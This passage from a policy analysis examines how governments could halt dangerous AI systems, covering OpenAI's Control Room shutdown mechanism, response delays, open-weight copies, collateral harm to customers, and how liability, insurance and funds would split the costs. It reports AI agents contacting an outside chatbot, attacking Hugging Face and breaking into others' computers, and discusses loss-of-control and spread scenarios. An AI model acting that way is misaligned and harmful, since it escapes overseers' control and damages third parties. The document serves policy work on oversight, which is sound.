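OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before the model produces more output for a job, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it blocks all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

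This design would suit a legal order well because OpenAI can stop a job without relying on an off switch in the researcher's own program, and a fault leaves the model off. A regulator could also test the 35-second figure in an unannounced drill.

Deciding quickly is the harder problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The training job ran for another two and a half hours before it stopped, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A faster shutdown switch would have made little difference unless OpenAI had also decided faster.

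The July break-in shows how much longer the decision can take. OpenAI began a security response on 5 July, after an internal service that its agents were misusing broke down, but the agents still attacked Hugging Face four days later. An outside official would usually be slower than the company, because company staff would have to recognise the emergency before reporting it.

The 35-second figure also applies only to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. When a model moves from research to staff use, it gains access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised setup and already have their own way to take a model offline. Congress should not assume that that method also takes 35 seconds.

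### Copies that the developer doesn't run

A halt on OpenAI's own machines would also stop customers' agents that rely on those machines, but not copies of OpenAI's models running elsewhere. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and Together AI's *Models / OpenAI* lists two of them for use on the company's service. To stop those copies, officials would have to write to Together AI. If somebody had downloaded the weights onto a private server, officials would have to find the server first.

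The same is true of some models whose weights are secret. Anthropic cannot shut down the copies of Claude it has delivered to the Pentagon, and the developer in the Brown example cannot shut down the firm's agent. Such contracts could let developers keep a remote off switch, but a customer that handles secret data may reasonably refuse to give an outside company that much access.

Finding these copies is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. As Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. A government that monitors only the largest data centres would miss many of these smaller sites.

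A shutdown order can come too late to be useful. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If it is impossible, the only useful preparation is to make other systems harder to attack. Governments should not count on more drastic measures instead. A RAND paper by Vermeer examined last-resort options for fighting an AI system that had spread around the world, including a global internet shutdown, and found them unreliable.

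### Who else loses service

A broader shutdown is more likely to catch the dangerous system, but it also cuts off more people who have nothing to do with it. In the Brown example, shutting down the building would stop the agent and every other tenant's software. If one tenant ran a hospital's patient records, the order could harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

Services can depend on each other in ways that even their owner overlooks. In July 2025, OpenAI's staff introduced a faulty code change to a control system that mainly handled low-priority work but also handled some live services. The change made one model less reliable for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function less reliable for about 35, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). A poorly targeted shutdown could cause similar disruption for much longer.

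The timing of a shutdown matters in financial markets. Suppose dozens of trading firms use the same model to price bonds. Shutting it down at eleven in the morning would take them all out of the market at once, and prices could swing wildly. If officials had found a dangerous capability that nobody was using yet, they could order the shutdown for after trading closed. If an agent was already emptying accounts, they would have to act immediately and perhaps ask the exchange to suspend trading too.

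In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, since one could disrupt daily work around the world. For a hospital, the cheapest plan is often to return to an earlier version of the same model. That works if the fault is in the new version, but not if both versions share it or if the developer has lost control of its systems. In either of those cases, the hospital needs a tested substitute from another developer, running on another company's machines.

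Substitute models also need spare capacity. If a popular model went offline, thousands of its customers would turn to the same few substitutes within minutes, and a clinic could have to wait behind advertising agencies. Essential users should therefore have reserved capacity, which somebody has to pay for even when it sits idle.

### Practising the whole chain

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write down how staff should escalate a problem, hold regular exercises, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The alert that OpenAI's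 staff let pass in June 2026 supports their recommendation on escalation.

Governments have begun to practise their part in responding to an AI crisis. RAND runs exercises that simulate a meeting of the most senior US national security officials during such a crisis. They help show what these officials would decide, but they don't test whether anyone could carry out the decision.

A better drill would start with a realistic alert at two in the morning. The company's staff would have to recognise it and call the government, an official would have to choose a layer and reach the right person, and that person would have to stop a real but harmless job. A hospital would switch to its fallback at the same time. The government should measure the time from the alert, not from the order, because otherwise a company could report a fast shutdown even if hours had passed before the order was given.

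### Naming the recipient and paying for readiness

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. The criticism is fair. The leading House bill, for instance, would probably not cover the mid-sized firm that runs the dangerous copy in their example.

An order should name the party that can stop the system and the layer at which it must act. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The answers may change within hours, so an order should also name a fallback. For example, it could give the firm one hour to stop its agent and require the data centre to disconnect the firm's machines if the firm misses that deadline. This would work only if officials already had a current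 list of emergency contacts at hosts and carriers as well as developers.

The law should settle who pays for these measures before an emergency. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI will not pass its monitoring costs directly to customers. That is one large developer's voluntary decision, and it does not help a hospital pay for a second model.

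If each customer decided for itself whether to buy a fallback, too few would. Suppose a tested fallback costs a hospital $200,000 a year, and a three-day shutdown without one would cost it $2 million. If the chance of such a shutdown is 5 per cent a year, the fallback saves the hospital an average of only $100,000 a year, so the hospital would sensibly not buy it. But that calculation excludes the harm a dangerous model could do to people while officials hesitated to turn it off because hospitals depended on it.

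A sensible division of costs would make developers and hosts pay for their own switches and on-call staff, because they earn money from the systems and know how to build the controls. Essential customers would pay for their own fallbacks, though public money would cover those of public hospitals. The government would pay for its officials and the contact list. Small hosts could reasonably object to staffing a control room day and night, so the law might require them only to answer an emergency telephone line and be able to disconnect a single customer.

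These costs would be permanent. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If so, a drill held only once would be worth very little.

Drills will sometimes go wrong, and the law should also set out who pays when they do. If a drill takes down a live service because the company built its switch badly, the company should compensate its customers. If the outage happens because officials insisted on a wider test than the agreed plan allowed, the government should pay.

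## Which liability, insurance and fund schemes could cover an AI emergency?

Existing kinds of scheme could cover most of the response costs and underlying harm from an AI emergency, but very little of what companies and customers lose when the system is switched off. The American Superfund law is the best model for response costs, because it lets one agency order a clean-up and charge for it. Nuclear liability law shows how a whole industry can pay for an accident too big for one company. The AI liability bills of late 2026 would mainly help people harmed by a runaway system.

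### Superfund: clean it up or get the bill

Congress passed Superfund, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites. Section 107 makes four groups liable for the cost: the site's current owner and operator, whoever owned or ran it when the waste arrived, the companies that sent the waste, and hauliers that chose the site. Liability is strict. If there is no reasonable way to divide the harm, the government can collect the whole cost from any one liable party, which can then sue the others for their shares.

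*General Electric Co. v. Browner*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes three options the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has at a contaminated site. The EPA can clean up the site and bill the responsible companies under section 107, ask a federal judge to order the companies to clean it up, or issue that order itself under section 106. To issue its own order, the EPA needs only to find that there "may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" to the public or the environment.

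An order under section 106 works like this:

1. The agency orders a company to clean up. The company can't yet ask a court to review the order.
2. If the company refuses, the agency can do the work with public money and sue. A judge can impose daily fines for wilful refusal "without sufficient cause", as the text on GovInfo puts it, and section 107 adds punitive damages of up to three times the public cost.
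3. If the company obeys, it has 60 days after finishing the work to ask for its money back with interest. If the agency says no, the company can sue.

If the agency spends $10 million because a company refused, the company may owe that $10 million, another $30 million in punitive damages, and fines of roughly $70,000 a day at recent rates.

Under the repayment rule, a company that was never liable under section 107 recovers all its reasonable costs, even if the agency had good reason to issue the order, while a liable company recovers only what it spent on measures that were arbitrary or unlawful. If $4 million of a liable company's $10 million clean-up paid for digging that the agency had no rational basis to demand, the company gets $4 million. The original law offered no repayment, according to a court opinion in Environmental Law Reporter (1995), and Congress added the rule in 1986.

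### General Electric's challenge

General Electric, which had discharged toxic chemicals into the Hudson River for decades, sued in 2000 to have section 106 orders declared unconstitutional. Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes somebody's property. According to *General Elec. Co. v. Whitman*, an earlier ruling in the case, the company saw a "Hobson's choice" between obeying without a hearing and risking enormous penalties. A company that obeyed could get a hearing only after completing the clean-up, often years later. General Electric also argued that an order by itself hurt a company's share price and raised its borrowing costs.

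The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency in *General Electric v. Jackson* in 2010. It reasoned that an order alone takes no property, because a company that refuses pays nothing until the agency has sued it. The judge then decides afresh whether the company was liable, and can waive the fines if the company had a good reason to refuse. The court did not treat a fall in the share price as a loss of property that required a hearing. *If you mention extortion one more time …* (2010), from the law firm McGuireWoods, called the case the last major constitutional challenge to these orders. Another firm, Seyfarth, thought the ruling might have broadened the "sufficient cause" defence, which would make refusing a little safer.

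This reasoning would not carry over well to an AI shutdown, because it assumes the company can refuse the order without causing serious harm. A company can leave contaminated soil in the ground while a judge considers the case, but a company that leaves its AI agents running in a hospital's network to get a hearing may cause the disaster the order was meant to prevent. This is another reason to guarantee the company a hearing within days of the order.

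### What Superfund would pay for

Superfund is strongest on response costs. Section 107 also lets private parties recover their clean-up costs if they followed the national response plan. Under an AI version, Hugging Face could have billed OpenAI in July for rebuilding its machines and hiring forensic specialists, without proving that anyone was careless.

The repayment rule would also fix the main unfairness in the maritime rules, which can leave a blameless owner to bear its whole loss. A host that had secured its machines properly could recover the cost of obeying an order to trace and remove somebody else's agents. Modal's customer probably couldn't have recovered that cost, because Superfund's defence for damage done by third parties requires due care and the customer had left its service unsecured.

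Superfund doesn't compensate neighbours for illness or ruined property, so they have to sue under other laws. It repays a company for what it spent obeying an order, but not for lost sales. If Anthropic had received such an order in June and won its claim, it might have recovered the cost of its engineers' time on the new classifier, but not its refunds to subscribers, and its customers would have received nothing.

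If the companies responsible for the pollution are bankrupt or can't be found, the US Superfund trust fund pays. Taxes on oil and chemicals originally supplied much of its money. Congress let those taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and restored them only in 2021 and 2022. In the meantime, general taxpayers paid a growing share. An AI fund would face the same risk if its levy needed regular renewal.

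### Price-Anderson: every reactor pays for one accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 spreads the cost of nuclear accidents that one company could not afford. Owners of American nuclear power plants must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, owners pay an equal share of the rest for each large reactor they have, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these charges "retrospective premiums" because they are due only after an accident. A court can raise them by up to 5 per cent if claims exceed the money available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, one of which no longer operates.

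| Source of money | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Extra 5 per cent | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

An accident costing $2 billion would use up the site's insurance and leave $1.5 billion to divide, or about $15.8 million per reactor. A very large accident would be harder to pay for quickly because payments are capped at about $25 million per reactor a year. Collecting the full $158 million for each reactor would take more than six years. If damages exceeded the insurance and reactor payments combined, Congress has promised only to consider further relief.

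The Price-Anderson Act covers states' extra emergency spending and harm outside the plant, including evacuation costs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The regulator separately requires owners to carry about $1 billion of insurance for cleaning up the plant. The Act does not compensate owners for lost electricity sales or factories that lose their supply.

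One objection to a cap is that it protects the owner from the worst consequences of its own mistakes. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination outside the Fukushima plant would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then roughly $120 billion, more than seven times the American maximum. But removing the cap is not enough. Japanese law set no limit on the Fukushima operator's liability, and the operator still needed the state to advance the money.

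The shared premium has the useful side effect of giving each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants. If six AI developers each owed up to $500 million for an accident at any of them, they would probably want to check one another's test environments, but they would be less willing to let competitors inspect their own.

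A pool like this would be harder to build for AI. Reactors are similar enough for equal shares to be reasonable, but models are not. Running a reactor also requires a licence, which the regulator can make conditional on insurance, while running a model does not. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which considers nuclear liability as a precedent for AI, warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A reactor accident happens at one site, but if copies of an agent rob 40 banks over three months, the insurers may have one claim or 40, and the number could determine whether the shared layer pays anything.

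### Making developers liable

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if creators "are liable for what they build and generate", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But they may not be liable now. One obstacle is that the federal hacking law requires intent. Courts also have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between developer and user, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

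Two proposals from the autumn would change this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law and impose both criminal and civil liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the fullest account of the bill's tests, in Chinese. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

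Some earlier proposals went further on how to divide liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In July the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state bill that would impose strict liability on developers for catastrophic harm. It also drafted a separate product liability bill that deals more fully with cases where several companies share the blame.

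| Proposal | When the developer pays | When others pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | An operator knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| CLAIM Act draft | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Not reported |
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty or strict liability | A deployer misused or altered the system; it can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent |
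| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Its model caused catastrophic harm | Not its subject |
| Model bill on product liability | Its model was defective | Distributors and deployers can share liability according to their contribution |

Since OpenAI knew in July that its models could hack, a suit under the Senate bill would have depended on whether its test environment was a reasonable safeguard. Under Trahan's draft, Hugging Face would not have had to argue that point. At a hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged senators to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

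None of this had become law by early December. At that time, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework also calls for "developer accountability" (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*), but that term could mean anything from strict liability to a duty to file reports.

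A developer can avoid the effect of a liability rule by making its business customers promise to cover its losses. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void such terms. It would also treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. This would be harsh on companies that publish model weights, because people routinely strip the safeguards out of downloadable models. A court could well find such an alteration foreseeable and hold Z.ai liable for what a stranger did with GLM-5.2, although collecting the money from a company in China might be hard.

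These proposals cover underlying harm and usually the victim's own response costs. The hacking law counts lost revenue from interrupted service and the cost of restoring data as losses. But the proposals do little for customers who lose a service because the government has switched it off. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, even when the defendant's fault is clear. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled against businesses that had lost trade when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A clinic that cancelled appointments after an AI shutdown would have similar trouble recovering its lost income.

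### Charging for disasters that haven't happened

Ordinary damages do not deter a company from risking a disaster so large that the company could never pay for the harm, or that no court would be left to hear the case. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when a developer's model causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took, even without malice.

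Suppose a developer's decision creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that ends up in court. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer face that cost in advance, the court would have to award ten times as much whenever the near miss occurs:

$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million

$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

The mechanism gives a developer a reason to care about risks that no claimant will ever be able to sue over. But a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, which is even harder than pricing the oil spill that a salvor prevented. If the near miss caused $5 million of actual damage, the $1 billion award would be 200 times that amount, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional.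 Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, since a billion-dollar award does little to deter a company that can't pay it. But California doesn't let companies insure against punitive damages.

Weil's proposal covers underlying harm, and deliberately charges more than the actual victims lost. It leaves shutdown losses and customer losses alone.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could ensure that a small or failing company can pay its victims. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers have generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. But many of those policies cover AI only because they don't mention it, and insurers have begun to address it explicitly. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W.R. Berkley,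 a large insurer, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy.

Available cover is also small next to the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although another source disputed the figure.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), AI insurance researcher Cristian Trout draws on the nuclear precedent to propose making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. He would cap that liability and require developers to insure it. Exclusive liability gives victims one company to sue, and hosts and operators need not all buy cover for the same accident. But it also removes most of the operator's reason to be careful, and an operator may contribute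 to an AI emergency, for example by giving an agent the password to a bank.

Developers required to carry insurance may struggle to buy it. Insurers have few incidents to study, so a cautious one might charge an enormous premium or refuse to quote. A developer could set up its own insurance company, but that company would go bankrupt if the developer did. A mutual insurer owned by all the developers would be sounder, because its members would pay for each other's accidents, much as reactor owners do.

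Liability insurance pays for harm to others for which the policyholder is liable, and a cyber policy can pay for the policyholder's own response costs. Neither would normally help someone harmed by a downloaded model if the model's user had no policy.

### A fund for the bills nobody pays

An industry fund could pay when the operator is bankrupt or unknown, as the oil pollution funds do for tanker spills. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by Iskandar Haykel of the advocacy group ARI, lists no-fault compensation as one of three approaches to harm from AI agents, alongside ordinary lawsuits and legal immunity for developers that adopt safeguards. Under a no-fault scheme, victims have to prove the harm but not who was to blame. The United States already compensates vaccine injuries this way and funds the payments with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

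*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against the largest losses and charge them fees according to their risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk through a survey designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research. Taxpayers would still guarantee the payouts, because the fees would not create a reserve large enough to cover a catastrophe.

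A fund for response costs could be much smaller. A levy of 0.2 per cent on an industry with $100 billion of annual revenue would raise $200 million a year. That would pay for 13 investigations if each cost as much as the highest estimate of what OpenAI spent tracing its agents in July.

What the levy is charged on matters more than its rate. A charge on revenue would miss companies that give their model weights away. A charge on rented computing would reach people who run downloaded models in the cloud, but not those who run them on their own machines. Either charge would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. The fund would therefore need the right to recover its money from whoever caused the emergency, though this would work only if they could be found and could pay.

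### When the government orders the shutdown

Cloud contracts generally leave the customer with the loss. Amazon's standard agreement excuses either side from failures beyond its reasonable control, including those caused by "acts or orders of government". Its uptime commitments have a similar exception. Even without these exceptions, the agreement limits most claims to the previous 12 months' fees. A hospital that paid $50,000 a month and lost $2 million in a three-day government-ordered shutdown would therefore probably recover nothing, and at most $600,000.

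The customer's best argument would be that the order was within the company's control. That argument would have been weak against Anthropic in June, because the government acted on a disputed report about a product that had harmed nobody. It would be much stronger against a developer that ignored an alarm for twelve days and then received a shutdown order because its agents had attacked somebody.

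Insurance would not help much either. Ordinary business interruption cover requires physical damage, which is why most American courts rejected claims from restaurants that closed under Covid-19 orders. The usual property form excludes seizure or destruction "by order of governmental authority", unless officials ordered the destruction to stop a covered fire from spreading. Today, that exception might cover someone like Charles Hall, who lost his goods when officials blew up a building in Boston, but a company whose servers officials wiped to stop an AI agent probably wouldn't be covered.

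Cyber policies can pay out without physical damage, and some cover a company that shuts down its own network to contain an attack. Many exclude seizure or destruction by a public authority. This may reward hosts for acting early, since one that disconnects an infected machine an hour before a government order arrives may have a claim, while one that waits for the order may not.

Insurers could sell cover for ordered shutdowns if enough companies wanted it. Food manufacturers can already buy policies that pay for some government-ordered recalls. An AI policy might pay a hospital a fixed amount for each day its model was unavailable, which would avoid disputes over lost profits. But one order could stop the same model at thousands of hospitals, so the insurer would face all the claims at once.

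None of the liability bills or insurance proposals above would pay a developer for its shutdown losses. Poultry farming has a useful precedent. When American officials order a flock destroyed because of bird flu, the government pays the farmer for the birds it kills but not for those already dead from the disease. A farmer who reports an outbreak early therefore receives more. Since the end of 2024, some farms have also had to pass a biosecurity audit to qualify for payment.

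An AI law could copy those conditions and pay part of a company's shutdown losses only if the company had reported the problem promptly and kept its safeguards in order. Covering shutdown losses would go further than even the poultry scheme, which does not pay farmers for the months when their sheds stand empty.

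## How would each model divide the costs of the same AI emergency?

In the hypothetical emergency below, the developer would pay between nothing and $90 million of a $150 million bill, depending on which of six bodies of law applied. Its customers would bear their own $60 million of losses under all six. The rules on payment also affect when people act. A state that ignores everyone else's losses has reason to switch a system off at a 4 per cent chance of disaster, although counting those losses justifies a shutdown only above 22 per cent.

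### The invented case

A company sells AI agents that do bookkeeping for other businesses. The agents start breaking into outside organisations' computers, and the government orders the company to stop the service, which stays off for three days. The costs are:

- Response costs of $20 million, which the government's cyber agency spends.
- Shutdown losses of $30 million, from lost sales, refunds and customers who never come back.
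- Customer losses of $60 million.
- Underlying harm of $40 million, which the agents did before the stop.

A buyer would pay $300 million for the model's weights. If the danger was real, the agents would have done another $500 million of damage without the stop. In the mistaken version, the intrusions had ended before the stop and before the agency spent its $20 million, so the stop prevented nothing. The officials' mistake was unreasonable because they had a log showing that the intrusions were over and did not read it.

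Some further assumptions apply throughout. One solvent company is the developer, operator and host, and it obeys at once. No insurance covers the event, and customers bear their own losses under their contracts. The victims can't prove carelessness, so they recover their $40 million only where liability is strict. If they could prove it, the developer would pay that sum in every row. The figures are in millions of dollars and exclude fines, interest and legal fees.

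| Model | Version | Developer | State | Customers | Victims | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal intervention | Real | 90 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Coastal intervention | Mistaken | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Salvage | Real | 56 | 0 | 60 | 40 | −6 |
| Salvage | Mistaken | 30 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Utility control | Both | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Superfund | Real | 50 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Superfund | Mistaken | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
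| US takings law alone | Both | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, sponsor's draft | Both | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

### Why the entries differ

The coastal rows combine the power to intervene with the strict liability of the oil pollution treaties, and assume a liability cap of at least $60 million. If the danger was real, the developer pays for the response and the harm, and bears its own shutdown losses. If the stop was an unreasonable mistake, the state pays its own response costs and owes the developer $30 million. If the mistake was reasonable, the costs would be divided as they are for a real danger.

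The customers' entry is the least certain in these rows. It treats customers like cargo owners whose delivery is late. They could argue that they are more like fishermen harmed by clean-up detergent, because the treaties also cover damage caused by the clean-up. If that argument succeeded and the cap was high enough, the developer would pay the whole $150 million when the danger was real. If customers could also claim against a state that made an unreasonable mistake, the state's share would rise to $110 million.

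Salvage law can't force anyone to stop, so these rows assume that the developer let an outside security firm do the work, which cost the firm $20 million. The firm saved no property, but it receives its expenses plus a 30 per cent uplift, or $26 million. Its entry is negative because it makes a $6 million profit. If the agents had been about to corrupt the only copy of the model, the developer would still have paid $26 million, made up of a typical 7 per cent reward of $21 million and $5 million in special compensation. In the mistaken version, the firm had the same log as the officials and could not reasonably have seen a threat, so it loses its $20 million.

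The utility row uses the payment rule from the Campbell coal plant, where the regulator spread the cost of obeying an order over the people it was meant to protect. The "others" are organisations that the agents might have attacked next. Applying the rule this way is generous to the developer, because Campbell's owner had not caused any danger, and a regulator might well refuse to make strangers pay for a company that lost control of its agents. The row's split also depends on the charge remaining valid if the order was a mistake, which is still unsettled. Utility law would help more by keeping the service running under supervision, which could avoid much of the customers' $60 million loss.

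Under Superfund, the agency bills the developer for the response but not for the victims' other losses. The "mistaken" row assumes that a court would refuse to make the developer pay for arbitrary work, but the developer still gets nothing for its lost sales.

Takings law gives the same result in both versions because a three-day order that costs a tenth of the model's value is very unlikely to be a taking. Deleting the only copy, however, would allow the developer to claim up to $300 million, and its claim would be much stronger in the mistaken version.

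The AI Kill Switch Act's row is based on the assumptions that the company earns enough for the draft to cover it and that the intrusions count as a loss of control. The second assumption is needed because $40 million in damage is below the draft's threshold. The draft requires the company to preserve the weights, so the company avoids the $300 million loss. All other losses fall on whoever would bear them under takings law. The company would have good reason to obey, because it could be fined $60 million for refusing for three days, twice what it would lose from the shutdown.

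### When each side would stop the service

Stopping the service can't undo the $40 million of harm, so the cost of stopping is $20 million + $30 million + $60 million = $110 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of further harm, multiplied by $500 million, exceeds $110 million.

| Who decides | What they count | Calculation | Stops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Every cost of stopping | 110 ÷ 500 | 22% |
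| State | Only its own response costs | 20 ÷ 500 | 4% |
| Company liable for all the harm | Its own shutdown losses | 30 ÷ 500 | 6% |
| Company with liability capped at $100 million | Its own shutdown losses | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Company liable for all the harm | Its own and its customers' losses | 90 ÷ 500 | 18% |

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of further harm. Stopping the service would then prevent an average of $50 million of harm at a cost of $110 million. Under takings law or the Kill Switch draft, the agency would have to pay only $20 million, so if it looked only at its own budget, it would consider stopping the service worthwhile.

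The draft before the U.S. House of Representatives does little to correct this. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules about companies' shutdown tools, but the emergency power requires only that an order be proportionate and doesn't expressly require officials to consider customers' losses.

Officials can justify acting sooner if their order is narrower. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records that the government later authorised the release of Anthropic's restricted models to specific trusted partners. If officials in the invented case could safely exempt the customers who would suffer most, and this reduced customer losses to $20 million, the threshold would fall from 22 to 14 per cent.

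The company can also stop the service before any order arrives. If it stops early enough, the state has no response costs, so the total cost of stopping is $90 million and the right threshold is 18 per cent. A company liable for the full $500 million would ignore its customers' losses and stop at 6 per cent, which is too early. In practice, fear of losing customers for good would probably make it wait longer.

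With liability capped at $100 million, the company would wait until the chance of harm was above 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, for example, the expected harm is $100 million, but the company expects to pay only $20 million of it, so it would rather take the risk than lose $30 million. A company with only $100 million in assets would behave the same way even without a legal cap.

If the developer were fully liable for the harm, requiring it to compensate customers for a voluntary stop would lead it to stop the service at the right level of risk. With liability capped at $100 million, the same rule would work very badly, because the developer would keep the service running until the chance of disaster reached 90 per cent.

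### Why full payment can weaken caution

Economists have studied a similar problem with land that the government may take for a road. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found that if the owner's use of the land doesn't affect the government's decision, it is efficient to pay the owner nothing and inefficient to pay the land's full value.

Full payment makes a risky investment look safe. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a feature that will earn $12 million, unless the government permanently shuts the model down first. If the chance of a shutdown is 25 per cent, the feature will earn an average of $9 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer shouldn't build it. But if the state promises to replace the lost earnings, the developer will build it because it gets $12 million even if the model is shut down.

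Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, set out the mathematics. An owner invests *x* in property worth *V(x)*, the chance of a taking is *p*, and compensation is *C(x)*. The best investment for society satisfies:

(1 − *p*) × *V′(x)* = 1

The owner's own best choice satisfies:

(1 − *p*) × *V′(x)* + *p* × *C′(x)* = 1

*V′(x)* is the extra value from investing one more dollar, and *C′(x)* is the extra compensation. The two conditions match only if *C′(x)* is zero, so that the owner receives a fixed sum or nothing, however much it invested.

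An AI developer can also affect whether a shutdown happens. Suppose that spending $1 million on better containment would reduce the yearly chance of a three-day shutdown from 10 to 2 per cent. If the company bears the full $30 million loss from a shutdown, the containment saves it an average of $2.4 million a year. If the state pays half the loss, the saving is $1.2 million and the containment is still worth buying. If the state pays for the whole loss, the company saves nothing by preventing shutdowns, and only its liability to victims gives it a reason to be careful.

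Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, would leave such losses to the market because uncertainty about government action is much like other business risks. If a developer loses $30 million because a rival releases a better model, nobody expects the state to repay it. Kaplow (1989) later used a model in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* to show that private insurance could give investors the same protection as government relief. An insured company pays for the risk it takes through its premium, while taxpayers cover the cost of free relief.

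But companies often can't buy this insurance. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, notes that earlier work on takings and legal change found no insurance against the risks it considered, and Masur and Nash (2010) discuss moral hazard (the tendency of insured people to take less care) as one explanation for its absence. Kaplow's partial answer is that shareholders can spread their money over many companies and so need no insurance. This answer holds for a large investor in an AI company, but not for a clinic that loses its only booking system.

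### Why paying nothing can invite overuse

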